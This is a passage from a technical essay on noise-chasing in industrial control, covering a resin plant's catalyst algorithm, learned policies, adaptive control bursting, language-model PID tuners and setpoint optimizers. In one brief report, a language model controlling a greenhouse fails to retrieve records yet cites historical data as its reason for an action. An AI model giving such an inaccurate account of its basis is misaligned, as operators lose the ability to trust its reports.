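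For the drifting process with an L of 0.2 and no extra delay, the index is 0.39 under full correction and 0.19 at a gain of 0.05. Both values show room for improvement, but neither shows whether the gain is too high or too low. The sign of the correlation between consecutive readings distinguishes the two cases. The correlation is about −0.49 under full correction, because the controller overshoots, and about +0.30 at a gain of 0.05, because errors persist. It is zero at the best gain. With dead time, some correlation remains even under minimum-variance control, but only between readings closer together than the delay.

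The index has limits as a target. When a controller samples quickly compared with the speed of the process, minimum-variance control can require very large valve movements, and small errors in the model can then disrupt it. Harris and Seppala describe gentler benchmarks for such loops, including one in which the engineer chooses how fast a deviation should die away. A loop can score a perfect 0 while the plant still makes too much bad product. In that case, the plant has to reduce the disturbance or the dead time, and replacing the controller with an optimizer that has the same information would waste money.

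### The General Electric polymer plant

The resin plant that Vander Wiel and colleagues studied allows a comparison of adjustment by people, adjustment by an algorithm, and estimated results with no adjustment. Its five reactors normally received 50 gallons of catalyst per batch, on a coded scale. For a long time, experienced operators chose the exact amount by judgment. Later, they changed the amount by one gallon only when a control chart signaled, but they overrode this rule after an extreme reading or when the plant switched resin grades.

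The one-gallon step was loosely based on a rule of thumb that each extra gallon of catalyst raises viscosity by 0.75 units. The team's first model estimated an increase of 1.09 units, with a standard error of 0.22. After analyzing more data from the same year, the team settled on 1.5. If that figure is right, the rule of thumb understates the catalyst's effect by half, and a controller based on the rule would over-correct.

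Suppose a batch is 3 units too viscous. Under the rule of thumb, the operator would use 4 gallons less catalyst to remove the error, but at the actual 1.5 units per gallon, that lowers viscosity by 6 units. Correcting every error this way would give an actual gain of 2, the point at which the swings never die out. Even the team's more cautious algorithm would have produced a variance about 39% above the minimum if it had used the rule of thumb's 0.75 units per gallon. The chart scheme limited the harm because it allowed only small, infrequent adjustments.

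The algorithm the team installed multiplied the last batch's catalyst adjustment by 0.8, then subtracted 0.4 gallons for each unit the last viscosity reading was above 100. If a batch with no adjustment read 5 units high, the algorithm would reduce the catalyst by 2 gallons for the next batch, enough to lower viscosity by 3 units. It didn't correct the other 2 units because, according to the model, they came from measurement error and from drift that would fade by itself. If the next batch was exactly on target, the algorithm would shrink the reduction to 1.6 gallons.

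Vander Wiel and colleagues measured performance by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared deviation from target:

| Form of control | 1988 (106 batches) | 1989 (213 batches) |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst held constant (estimated) | 6.00 | 8.62 |
| Control actually in use | 4.15 (operators) | 3.48 (algorithm) |
| Algorithm with no laboratory delays (estimated) | 2.96 | 3.37 |

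In 1988, the operators' adjustments reduced the root mean squared error by about 30% compared with leaving the catalyst alone. This cut the mean squared error by about half, whereas adjusting the funnel increases variation. The algorithm would have cut the mean squared error by about three quarters, but it depended on prompt measurements. If every laboratory result had arrived one batch late, its estimated error in 1988 would have risen from 2.96 to 3.66, still lower than the operators' error.

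Only the figures for the control in use at the time are direct measurements. The team estimated the others by adding or subtracting the effect of the catalyst changes, assuming 1.5 units per gallon, so an error in that number would change the estimates. The two measured figures differ by only 16%, but this difference probably understates the algorithm's benefit, because the underlying disturbance seems to have been larger in 1989. A side-by-side test of operators and the algorithm on the same disturbances would have settled the question, but the plant did not run one.

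The team also tried to improve its forecasts by adding data, including temperatures during the reaction, the levels of several recovered chemicals, and readings from the other reactors. None of the larger models explained much more than the simple one. A modern AI optimizer might find patterns in those measurements that the team missed, but more inputs may not reduce the minimum achievable variation.

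The theory behind such schemes usually assumes that an adjustment takes full effect before the next reading and that the size of its effect is known. Triantafyllopoulos, Stillman and Harris consider these assumptions too restrictive for modern manufacturing. In the resin plant, the first was reasonable because each batch received its own dose of catalyst, but the second was not, because estimates of the catalyst's effect ranged from 0.75 to 1.5.

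### Finding the causes behind the drift

Successful control can make a special cause harder to see. In a 1988 article quoted by Vander Wiel and colleagues, MacGregor compared automatic control strategies to bandages that hide things the plant should improve. After installing the algorithm in the resin plant, the team noticed that it sometimes kept choosing too much or too little catalyst. Some change in the process had altered the amount needed to reach the target, and the algorithm was compensating for only part of that change.

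The algorithm's settings determine the size of the effect. Suppose a change in the process raises viscosity by 10.9 units. Without random variation, the first batch would be 10.9 units above target, the next 4.6, and the one after that 3.2. The deviation would then settle at about 2.8 units, so a large fault in the process would look small in measurements of the product.

Engineers often add integral action to a controller so that it removes such an offset completely. The team left it out because it would add variance if the model was correct and no lasting shift occurred. They also wanted to find and remove the cause of any lasting shift. Integral action would have returned the viscosity to 100, leaving evidence of the fault only in the record of catalyst additions.

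To detect these smaller offsets, the team installed a CUSUM chart, which keeps one running total for high readings and another for low readings. The high total starts at zero. After each batch, the chart adds the deviation from target to it and subtracts an allowance of 1.4 units, resetting the total to zero if it would become negative. The low total works the same way in the other direction, and the chart signals when either total exceeds 9.45. If the viscosity stays 2.8 units high, the high total grows by an average of 1.4 per batch, so a signal takes about seven batches. An ordinary control chart with limits at three standard deviations would take about 44, because 2.8 units was one standard deviation of the controlled process.

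The team used one chart for each group of reactors that shared equipment, because experience indicated that most changes affected a whole group. A separate chart for each reactor would have received data slowly. A single chart for all five reactors would have diluted a fault in one with good readings from the others, and opposite shifts in two reactors could even have canceled each other.

The plant traced the signals to two physical faults. One was a catalyst feed valve that left some catalyst in the supply line, causing viscosity to spike when certain reactors came on or off line. The other, more widespread fault was that the reactors sometimes couldn't transfer heat fast enough. Most of the signals coincided with temperature problems, and an engineering study confirmed the fault.

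After the plant installed both the algorithm and the chart, the standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35%, and the share of product outside specification fell to nearly zero. The algorithm can't be given all the credit, because plant staff were also doing other engineering work. Reprogramming the reactors' temperature control, for instance, significantly reduced the variation by itself. The plant then began making major changes to its heat exchangers to remove the limit that the algorithm had been partly compensating for.

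## How can a learned controller come to chase noise?

General Electric's team used explicit estimates of the drift and the measurement error to calculate how strongly its catalyst algorithm should respond. In reinforcement learning, the strength of the response results from the simulator, the reward and the measurements the software receives during training. Engineers don't set it directly, so they may not know how strongly a policy reacts until they test it.

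### The gain inside a frozen policy

A policy may be a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, but near one operating point it usually behaves like a simple controller with a fixed gain. Engineers can find that gain by giving the policy two slightly different readings and comparing its actions. Suppose one degree of extra heat removes 0.01 percentage points of moisture in the resin dryer. If the policy adds half a degree when the reading rises by 0.01 points, enough to remove half the rise, its gain is 0.5.

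The best gain depends on how much of the movement in the readings is real. Suppose the true moisture drifts by a random amount at each step, with variance q, and each reading adds an independent measurement error with variance r. Let q be 4% of r. The controller corrects a fraction g of each measured error, so

next true deviation = (1 − g) × present true deviation − g × measurement error + new drift

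The three terms are independent, so their variances add. In a steady state, this gives

true variance = (g²r + q)/(g(2 − g))

Shi's formula describes the readings, while this one describes the product. The product's variance is lowest at a gain of 0.18, where it is 0.22r. At a gain of 1 it is 1.04r, because the controller transfers every measurement error in full to the product and new drift adds the other 0.04r. If the moisture test has a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the resin's moisture has a standard deviation of 0.024 points at the best gain and 0.051 points at a gain of 1.

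Suppose engineers train the policy in a simulator with perfect sensors. With r at zero, the formula becomes q/(g(2 − g)), which is lowest at a gain of 1, so good training will lead the policy to make full corrections. The simulator then predicts a variance of 0.04r, using the plant's value of r, but the actual variance in the plant is 26 times as high.

| Standard deviation of simulated measurement error | Gain that training finds | Variance in the simulator | Variance in the plant |
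|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.04r | 1.04r |
| One tenth of the true value | 0.83 | 0.05r | 0.75r |
| Half the true value | 0.33 | 0.12r | 0.27r |
| The true value | 0.18 | 0.22r | 0.22r |
| Twice the true value | 0.10 | 0.42r | 0.27r |

Adding a token amount of noise to the simulator barely helps, but the noise estimate doesn't have to be exact. Getting the standard deviation wrong by a factor of two in either direction raises the product's variance by about 22%. Plant staff can usually estimate it more accurately than that by testing the same sample several times. Comparing predicted results is a poor way to choose between simulators, because the one without noise will always look best.

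Random disturbances during training can also make a policy's output vary less. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a simulated reactor whose feed temperature varied at random around 66°C. The policy used the temperatures of the reactor and its jacket to set a valve's opening on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison controller used a neural network fitted to data from the reactor at steady state. When both networks received the same measurements, the trained policy's output varied by about 0.005 and the comparison network's by about 0.05.

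The reward in that experiment had no term for valve movement, so the policy became smooth without explicit instruction. However, the two networks differed in both training method and exposure to disturbances, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The random variation was also a real change in the feed, whereas a sensor error leaves the reactor unchanged.

### Movement, memory and extreme actions

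A reward that counts only deviations from target doesn't penalize valve movement. In the drifting dryer, the adjustments have a variance of 2.04r under full correction and 0.04r at the best gain. Full correction moves the heater about seven times as far at each step, measured by standard deviation, and makes worse resin.

Engineers can put a price on movement, as Petersen's MPC does. Suppose the training cost includes λ times the square of each adjustment, measured by its effect on the product. In the simulator with perfect sensors, the average cost is then

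cost = q(1 + λg²)/(g(2 − g))

This is the formula for the true variance with λq in place of r, so training with λ = 25 leads to the same gain, 0.18, as training with realistic measurement noise. The penalty can make up for missing noise, but engineers need to know the noise to choose the right λ. If they later add realistic noise to the simulator and keep the old penalty, they will have allowed for the noise twice. A policy that can only choose its gain would then settle at about 0.07, and the product's variance would rise to 0.35r.

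A related method penalizes policies that don't respond smoothly. In 2021, Mysore and colleagues added two such penalties to reinforcement learning and tested the result on a quadrotor drone. One penalty grows when consecutive actions differ, and the other grows when the policy responds differently to two nearly identical states. The second penalty directly limits the gain, which is how much the action changes for a given change in a reading. Neither penalty accounts for how the plant drifts, so too much smoothing produces a policy that leaves real changes uncorrected.

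Some policies also learn to jump between the ends of their range, and the reward can encourage this. If the reward penalizes time spent off target but not heat use, the policy does best by drying wet resin as fast as possible, which means applying full heat until the reading crosses the target. Near the target, the action then depends on whether the reading is above or below it, which is often due to noise. If every action shifts the moisture up or down by one standard deviation of the measurement error, the resulting variance in the dryer example is about 0.9r, four times the minimum. Steps a fifth of that size would reduce it to about 0.28r, but the policy would then need at least 25 steps to remove a real shift of five standard deviations.

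A policy without memory can also come to chase noise. It calculates each setting from the latest reading alone, as in rule 3 of the funnel experiment but with partial correction. If a lasting change shifts the process, a policy with gain g leaves 1/(1 + g) of the shift in place. The loop becomes unstable at a gain of 1, so at least half of the shift always remains. Training to reduce this remainder will raise the gain, which increases the response to noise.

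Software that also receives its previous setting can avoid this conflict, because that setting is the sum of earlier corrections and so retains information from earlier readings. With dead time, the policy also needs its recent actions, or it will correct the same error again before the first correction takes effect. In one polymer reactor study reviewed by Bloor and colleagues, the researchers added past data to the policy's inputs to deal with delays. Petsagkourakis and colleagues instead used a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

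### Penalizing variation during training

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average total reward, so it will accept wide variation in exchange for a slightly better average. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, changed the objective to

average total reward − β × variance of total reward

where a larger β makes variation more costly. Earlier methods usually trained a second network to estimate the variance. The new method uses the fluctuations in the software's own estimates of future reward, which it has to calculate anyway.

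The team applied the method to manufacturing superconducting wire and measured quality by the critical current, the largest current the wire can carry without resistance. The policy adjusted the current and voltage of a heater's power supply.

| β | Mean critical current (amperes) | Standard deviation late in the run (amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 339.7 | 55.4 |
| 0.001 | 332.7 | 28.2 |
| 0.01 | 318.3 | 14.1 |
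| 0.1 | 322.6 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 329.3 | 21.3 |

With β at 0.01, the standard deviation fell by 74% and the mean current by 6.3%. The largest penalty was less effective. Panda and colleagues attribute this to the policy barely changing its actions, which made results inconsistent over a whole run.

The team trained and scored every policy inside a regression model fitted to 970 minutes of recorded production data, never on the production line itself. The model explained 99.6% of the variation in critical current, but recent values of the current were among its most important inputs. A model can achieve such a score largely by predicting that the current will stay near its last value, even if it mispredicts the effect of a heater adjustment.

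The team also wrote the formula for the noise, which increased near the limits of the heater's range and after large changes between consecutive actions. The quieter policy learned to avoid these noisy regions, so the 74% reduction depends on how much noise the formula put there. The experiment is good evidence that the training method can find quiet operating conditions in a model that contains them. A trial on the line would be needed to show whether the real process is quiet under the same conditions.

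### Why a plant's own data can mislead

A policy that keeps learning could use data from the plant to correct its simulator's mistakes. But the plant produces those data while a controller is acting on it, and the controller's reactions can hide how the plant responds. Estimating a plant's response under these conditions is called closed-loop identification.

Suppose the resin dryer's readings are white noise around 0.20%, and somebody has secretly disconnected the temperature dial, as the professor did with the controls at the mineral plant. The operator believes that one degree removes 0.01 points of moisture. After a reading of 0.23%, the operator turns the dial up by 3 degrees. The next reading is 0.20% on average, because the high reading was due to chance. The log now shows a 3-degree increase followed, on average, by a drop of 0.03 points.

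An optimizer that fits changes in moisture to changes in temperature would estimate that each degree removes 0.01 points of moisture, although the dial has no effect. If the operator had believed that each degree removes 0.02 points, they would have adjusted the dial by 1.5 degrees, and the optimizer would have estimated 0.02 from the log. More data would make either estimate more precise but no closer to the true effect of zero.

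The estimate can also have the wrong sign when the process drifts. Suppose 90% of a disturbance carries over from one reading to the next and there is no measurement error. A controller calculates each heat setting from the latest reading to remove half of the measured deviation. The resin tends to stay wet while the heat is high, so in a regression of moisture on the previous heat setting, heat appears to make the resin wetter, with an estimated effect about 1.45 times as large as the true drying effect.

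Enqvist explains in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* that feedback makes the control action depend on earlier noise, so many methods that work on an uncontrolled plant give biased estimates. If the only variation in the data comes from noise, a standard frequency-based estimate converges to minus the inverse of the controller's response, which contains no information about the plant.

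Estimates can still be accurate when the data include enough variation from outside the loop, such as deliberate setpoint changes, and the model can represent both the plant and its noise. In Enqvist's example with 10,000 samples, a model with a white-noise assumption was biased, while a model of the same plant with a suitable description of the noise was accurate.

A neural network fitted directly to control actions and outputs can also fail to recover the true plant, even with infinite data, according to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025). An alternative is to learn how the output responds to setpoint changes that engineers choose independently of the noise. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that this reduces the bias for nonlinear plants but does not eliminate it.

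A controller can get worse when it relearns from its own results, as Dinkla, Mulders and colleagues (2023) showed in *Closed-loop Aspects of Data-Enabled Predictive Control*. They simulated a motor driving two plates through flexible shafts and built a first controller from data recorded under random inputs, without feedback. This controller followed its target while a small random signal disturbed its inputs. They then built a second controller from the data the first had produced, and it tracked the target considerably worse.

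The researchers repeated the experiment with 120 noise sequences at each of 24 data lengths. As the amount of data grew, the error in the learned model shrank when the data was recorded without feedback, but eventually increased when the data came from the running controller. The averages include only runs that remained stable, so they omit the worst failures. A follow-up, *Closed-loop Data-Enabled Predictive Control and its equivalence with Closed-loop Subspace Predictive Control* (2024), proposes a method for removing this bias.

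### What exploration costs

Reinforcement learning usually supplies outside variation through exploration, in which the software tries actions other than the one it currently rates best. Zhuo's policy, for example, produced a probability distribution during training, and the software drew the valve opening from it at random. Engineers can turn this randomness off when they freeze a policy, but a policy that is still learning needs it.

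Every test move adds variation to the product. Suppose the optimizer runs the drifting dryer at its best gain, remembers its test moves, and doesn't correct for them. If the moves change the moisture with a standard deviation of h and the readings have a standard deviation of σ, the relative standard error in the estimated effect of heat after n readings is about σ/(h√n).

If the test moves are one tenth as large as the ordinary scatter in the readings, the optimizer needs 10,000 readings to reduce that error to 10%. These moves add about 6% to the variance of the product. Moves three times as large need only about 1,100 readings but add about 50% to the variance. With one sample every two hours, the small moves would take 2.3 years and the large ones three months.

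A plant can avoid some of this loss by running a short test when off-target product matters least, then freezing the result. Continuous exploration is harder to justify for slow processes with expensive samples, because the plant's response may change before the optimizer has measured it.

### How adaptive controllers drifted and burst

Engineers met these problems decades ago in adaptive controllers, which change their own gains while they run. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) found that, in a wide class of these controllers, a persistent disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one, could raise the gain without limit. The higher gain then excites fast responses in the plant that the controller's model leaves out, and the system becomes unstable.

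These algorithms can chase noise because of how they update the gain. Each change is proportional to a measured signal multiplied by an error, and a disturbance to the sensor appears in both. Their product therefore contains the square of the disturbance, which is never negative, so successive changes add up instead of canceling.

This can develop slowly. As a simplified example, suppose the controller of the drifting dryer starts at its best gain of 0.18 and, after every reading, raises the gain by 0.0001 times the squared error, in units of r. After about 1,000 readings the gain is 0.3, but the true variance has risen by only 15%, so a trial of that length would probably not reveal the problem. The gain reaches full correction (a gain of 1) after about 5,500 readings and the stability limit of 2 after about 8,000.

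Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practical designs. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), Anderson later described their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, and argued that restoring confidence required explanations and remedies. He had analyzed another failure of adaptive control, called bursting, in 1985.

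Bursting occurs in cycles. While a controller holds the plant steady, the readings contain little information about the plant's response, and noise moves the controller's estimates away from their correct values. Eventually the estimates become so poor that the loop becomes unstable and the plant starts to oscillate. These large movements contain plenty of information, so the estimates improve and the plant settles.

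Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* reduces the problem to a few equations. In one example, the plant has a constant disturbance *a* that the controller's model omits. The controller can still hold the output at its target of 1, but only because an error of *a* in its estimate of the plant compensates for the omission. With the other settings unchanged, this balance is stable when *a* is 0.9 but becomes unstable once *a* exceeds about 0.95. Just below that value, the output is still on target even though the controller is close to failure.

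Åström also considers sensor noise that enters the gain through the adaptation rule. In the simplest case, the variance of the output is

variance = b/(2 − c)

where b is the strength of the ordinary noise and c is the strength of the noise in the gain, when the two are independent. Raising c from 0 to 1 doubles the variance, and at 2 the variance becomes infinite.

The shape of the distribution also changes. When c is 1, about 82% of values lie within one standard deviation of the average, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. But about 1.4% lie more than three standard deviations away, five times the share in a normal distribution. Most of the record therefore looks calmer than ordinary noise with the same variance, and a short test could easily miss the bursts.

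*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) says that bursting can affect any dynamic system that is identified and controlled at the same time. This includes a plant run by an AI optimizer that keeps updating its plant model or policy in closed loop. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) found that insufficient variation in the data limits the worst-case performance of a wide class of estimation methods, and a better learning algorithm cannot recover information that the plant did not produce.

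One remedy was to stop adaptation while the errors were small enough to be noise. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes a version in which the controller updates its estimates only when the adaptation error exceeds a bound on the disturbance. Below that bound, it keeps controlling the plant with its existing estimates. The range of errors below the bound is called an adaptation dead zone, and it differs from a dead band, which stops the control action rather than the learning.

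A dead zone works best when the disturbance has a hard limit, and normally distributed noise has none. In the dryer example, a dead zone of three standard deviations would block 99.7% of the updates at first. But the remaining updates come from the largest readings and change the controller the most, so the initial drift would still continue at about 3% of its former speed. A wider zone slows the drift further but prevents the controller from learning about small real changes.

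Engineers still use dead zones. In *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023), they added one to an aircraft's adaptive autopilot so that small, noisy errors would not change its gains. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) describes a newer design that prevents the gain from drifting even when engineers don't know a bound on the disturbance. Its guarantee applies to a particular mathematical class of systems, which may not include a neural network that retrains itself on plant data.

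### Language models as process tuners

A language model can also set a controller's gains. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 badly tuned PID loops on simulated processes with dead time. For each loop, the model received a description of the response and had up to eight attempts to propose new gains. A loop counted as a success if it settled after a change of target, overshot by less than 15%, and ended within 1% of the target.

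DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 75% of the simpler processes and 79% of the more complex ones, while Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded on 89% and 77%, respectively. After specialized training, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B succeeded on its first attempt in 94% of all cases. Without that training, it solved only 13% of the simpler processes, and in every failed case it repeated the same controller gains each round, whatever feedback it received.

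None of these success criteria measures how strongly a loop amplifies sensor noise. One accepted solution from DeepSeek had a derivative gain of about 61, and the simulation sampled every 0.1 seconds. If the derivative term acted on unfiltered readings, a jump of 0.1% of the target in one reading would change the control signal by about 0.6, while holding the process at its target takes a signal of only 1.5. The conventional tuning formula gave the same derivative gain, so the language model did not introduce the problem, but the test could not have detected it.

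The examples in the prompt also influenced the gain. For the same process, DeepSeek set the proportional gain to 0.35 when given cautious examples and 3.6 when given aggressive ones. The higher gain produced an overshoot of 46%, and the automatic check rejected it. A prompt can therefore influence a language model's gain just as the reward influences a trained policy's, so engineers should test a change of wording as they would a change of tuning.

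Physical tests are rarer. *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) describes one in which GPT-4o controlled the heater and fan of a greenhouse about half a meter wide, with a live plant inside. All versions of the controller could follow the target temperature, but some of those that used a predictive model to compare possible actions kept oscillating near it. A version that consulted earlier experiments tended to set the heater close to fully on or fully off.

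When the prompt made low fan use the first priority, every version used the fan less, but those with predictive models tracked a falling target less accurately. The instruction discouraged using the fan rather than changing it often, so it did not directly address noise-chasing. In another test, the model failed to retrieve the records it needed but still set the heater to 75%, turned on the fan and cited historical data as its reason.

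A second agent that checks each action may not prevent overreaction. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), one language-model agent proposes power levels for two heaters, and another checks whether the proposal brings the average temperature closer to its setpoint. If not, a third agent revises the proposal. The check can catch a move in the wrong direction, but it would approve an unneeded correction when a chance error makes a reading too low, because extra heat would appear to bring the temperature closer to the setpoint.

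Shou and colleagues also cite a water-tank study in which a language model failed when it controlled the process directly. When it adjusted a PID controller's gains instead, it improved the response under normal conditions, but its updates became irregular when the sensor drifted. For the distillation column, Rosenthal recommends dividing the work between MPC and a language model. Every proposal from the language model would also go through an automatic check before the plant applied it. Rosenthal has not yet tested this combination as a complete system.

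## How do setpoint optimizers mistake noise for a better operating point?

A setpoint optimizer acts less often than the controllers below it, but its mistakes last longer. If a measurement error leads it to raise a dryer's temperature target, those controllers will hold the dryer at the wrong temperature until the optimizer's next cycle. Measurement errors can distort the plant model the optimizer uses to calculate the best target. A search for the best result also tends to pick settings that measurement errors happened to make look better than they are.

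### The optimization cycle

Commercial real-time optimization (RTO) usually repeats four steps:

1. Wait for steady state. The plant model describes only settled operation, so the software first checks that the measurements have stopped changing apart from noise.
2. Refit the model. The software averages recent measurements and adjusts uncertain parameters, such as the composition of the feed, until the model's predictions match the averages as closely as possible.
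3. Recalculate the optimum. Using the refitted model, the software searches for the most profitable setpoints that satisfy the limits on safety, quality and equipment.
4. Send the setpoints. A model predictive controller moves the plant to the new targets, and the cycle restarts after the plant has settled.

*Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto, 2016) describes this cycle in units that distill crude oil. The minimum interval between cycles is typically 30 minutes to 2 hours, and the software averages about an hour of readings taken every 30 to 60 seconds.

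A common test for steady state divides the average squared difference between consecutive readings by the variance of all the readings. For white noise the ratio is about 2, because the variances of two independent readings add. If the plant is still moving from one level to another, consecutive readings are close together compared with the total spread, and the ratio falls toward zero. The ratio also falls when part of each deviation from the average carries over to the next reading. If that fraction is c, the ratio is 2(1 − c), so with a carry-over of 90% it is only 0.2, even if the signal has wandered around the same average for weeks.

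### From a measurement error to a new setpoint

Averaging an hour of readings removes some of the noise, but often less than it would if the errors were independent. The average of 60 independent errors has a standard deviation about one eighth that of a single error. If 90% of each error carries over to the next reading, the ratio is about one half. Averaging does not reduce a constant calibration error.

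The refit turns the remaining error into an error in the model's parameters, and the optimization turns that into an error in the setpoints. For example, let T be a dryer's temperature in degrees above its usual setpoint, and suppose that its hourly profit in euros is

profit = constant + bT − cT²/2

The optimum is at T = b/c. Let c be 2 and let the true value of b be 0, so that the usual temperature is already the best one. If measurement error changes the fitted value of b to 4, the optimizer will raise the temperature by 2 degrees and the plant will lose €4 an hour. More generally,

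average loss = variance of the errors in b/(2c)

If these errors have a standard deviation of 4, the recommended temperatures scatter around the true optimum with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the average loss is again €4 an hour. A flatter peak increases this loss. Halving c halves the cost of a given temperature error but doubles the typical error, so the average loss rises to €8 an hour.

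Real systems have several parameters and setpoints. Yip and Marlin (2003), in *Results Analysis in a Constrained Real-Time Optimization (RTO) System*, used the corresponding matrix formula:

setpoint covariance = S × parameter covariance × Sᵀ

A covariance matrix contains the variance of each quantity and the covariance of each pair. Each entry of S is the change in one optimal setpoint per unit change in one parameter, and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. In the dryer example, S is 1/c.

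Noise also costs money when the most profitable setting lies at a limit, because the plant must keep a safety margin from that limit. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (2013) tested an algorithm with a margin of three standard deviations of the measurement noise, and the margin shrank as measurements accumulated. In simulations, more noise consistently led to poorer performance. Extending one noisy run from 100 to 500 iterations gradually brought the plant closer to its optimum, although the last operating points slightly exceeded the limit.

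### The optimizer's curse

Some optimizers have no plant model and compare settings by trying them. Suppose ten dryer temperatures all yield a profit of €1,000 an hour, and each trial has a random error with a standard deviation of €20. After one trial at each temperature, the highest of the ten results will average about €1,031, which is 1.54 standard deviations too high. Each trial is unbiased, but choosing the highest result favors the trial with the largest positive error.

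James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an average of 0.85 standard deviations when choosing among three equally good options and about 2 when choosing among thirty.

The curse can also make a plant keep changing its temperature. Suppose the optimizer adopts the winning temperature, measures its profit again, and replaces the old score with the new one. It will then switch to another temperature unless the new score ranks first or second among all eleven results, including the old one. Since all the temperatures are equally good, the chance of a switch is 9 in 11, or 82%. An optimizer that keeps the old score may instead fail to switch to a better setting, because that setting has to beat a lucky €1,031.

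Real differences between the settings reduce the effect. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave these results for three evenly spaced options, with gaps and overestimates in standard deviations of the measurement error:

| Gap between neighboring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
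| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |

Their original paper had put the overestimate at a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that in randomized experiments, the loss from a decision depends only on which option the experimenter chooses, not on how highly they rated it. If the ten temperatures are equally good, the plant loses only the cost of moving, whichever one it chooses. But a manager who judges the optimizer by the €1,031 will credit it with a gain of €31 an hour that doesn't exist.

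Smith and Winkler's remedy was to adjust each result toward what the plant already knew before comparing options. If real differences between settings have a standard deviation of s and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e, then

expected advantage = measured advantage × s²/(s² + e²)

where both advantages are relative to the average setting. Let s be €10 and e be €20. A setting that measures €40 above average in one trial is then probably only €8 better. Another setting that averages €12 above the rest over 16 trials is probably €9.60 better, because the error of its average is only €5, so the optimizer should prefer it. When every setting has had the same number of trials, the adjustment leaves the ranking unchanged but can still show that a move isn't worth its cost. The plant needs a reasonable estimate of s, and it can get one by repeating trials at several settings.

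### Learned search and learned models

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next setting to try. The model averages out part of the noise by pooling information from neighboring settings, but the user can lose this benefit at the last step by selecting the setting with the best single result. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) instead selects the setting with the best model estimate, then takes a new, independent measurement of it to get a fair value. For closed-loop use, *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) suggests multiplying each setting's expected improvement over a known baseline by the probability that it satisfies the limits, and choosing the setting with the highest product.

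The same bias appears in AI systems that try to improve themselves. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and under the simplest rule, the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

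Stricter acceptance rules did not produce better final versions than the simple rule, possibly because the system reused the same questions, so a lucky current version was already hard to replace. A stricter test might likewise add little in a plant that keeps old scores. That would depend on how fast the process drifts, because old scores eventually become irrelevant.

More data doesn't solve the problem when the model is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average, is built from randomized data, and passes a check on separate data, yet greatly overstates the value of the option the optimizer chooses. That option comes from a region with little data, where the model's errors are large.

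Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) found false optima even inside the range of the training data in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*. They simulated a vinyl acetate plant and trained two types of model on its measurements. The hybrid model combined known mass balances with a neural network for the reaction rates, while the black-box model used a neural network for the whole reactor. The team trained 20 copies of each type from different starting points, and the copies made nearly identical predictions on validation data. But the worst hybrid model recommended settings that would lose close to 30% of the plant's profit, and the worst black-box model recommended settings that would lose over 50%.

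The data contained enough information to find the right optimum. When the team fitted rate equations of the correct form to a small part of the data, with 1% measurement noise, the recommended settings lost only 1.3% of the profit. Five of the six neural-network versions failed, including some trained on noise-free data. The exception was trained on direct measurements of the reaction rates, which a plant would not normally have.

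Thin margins help explain why a model that predicts well can still lead to poor setpoints. At the simulated plant's optimum, profit was 7.4% of revenue, so overestimating revenue by 1% would overstate profit by about 14%. Engineers often treat close agreement between copies of a model as a sign of certainty, but such agreement between the 20 copies did not prevent poor choices. Dake and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can find a known optimum before considering it for a plant.

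### Three months at a Brazilian refinery

Câmara and colleagues examined two commercial real-time optimization packages running on crude oil distillation units at two Brazilian refineries. Their operating data came from one package, which ran 1,000 cycles in three months with a model of about 100,000 equations.

The package tested for steady state with the ratio described above, but it let users set a minimum value for the differences between consecutive readings. A high minimum raises the ratio, so a signal can pass even while it is moving. Over 23 days, the original test classed eight flow and temperature signals as steady between 0% and 7% of the time. With the users' settings, the range was 81% to 99.5%. Drift made the original test too strict. The adjusted test was sometimes too lenient, and the software then fitted its steady-state model to data from a plant that was still changing.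 The team could not determine which version was better because they would have had to compare the results with the true optimum, which was unknown.

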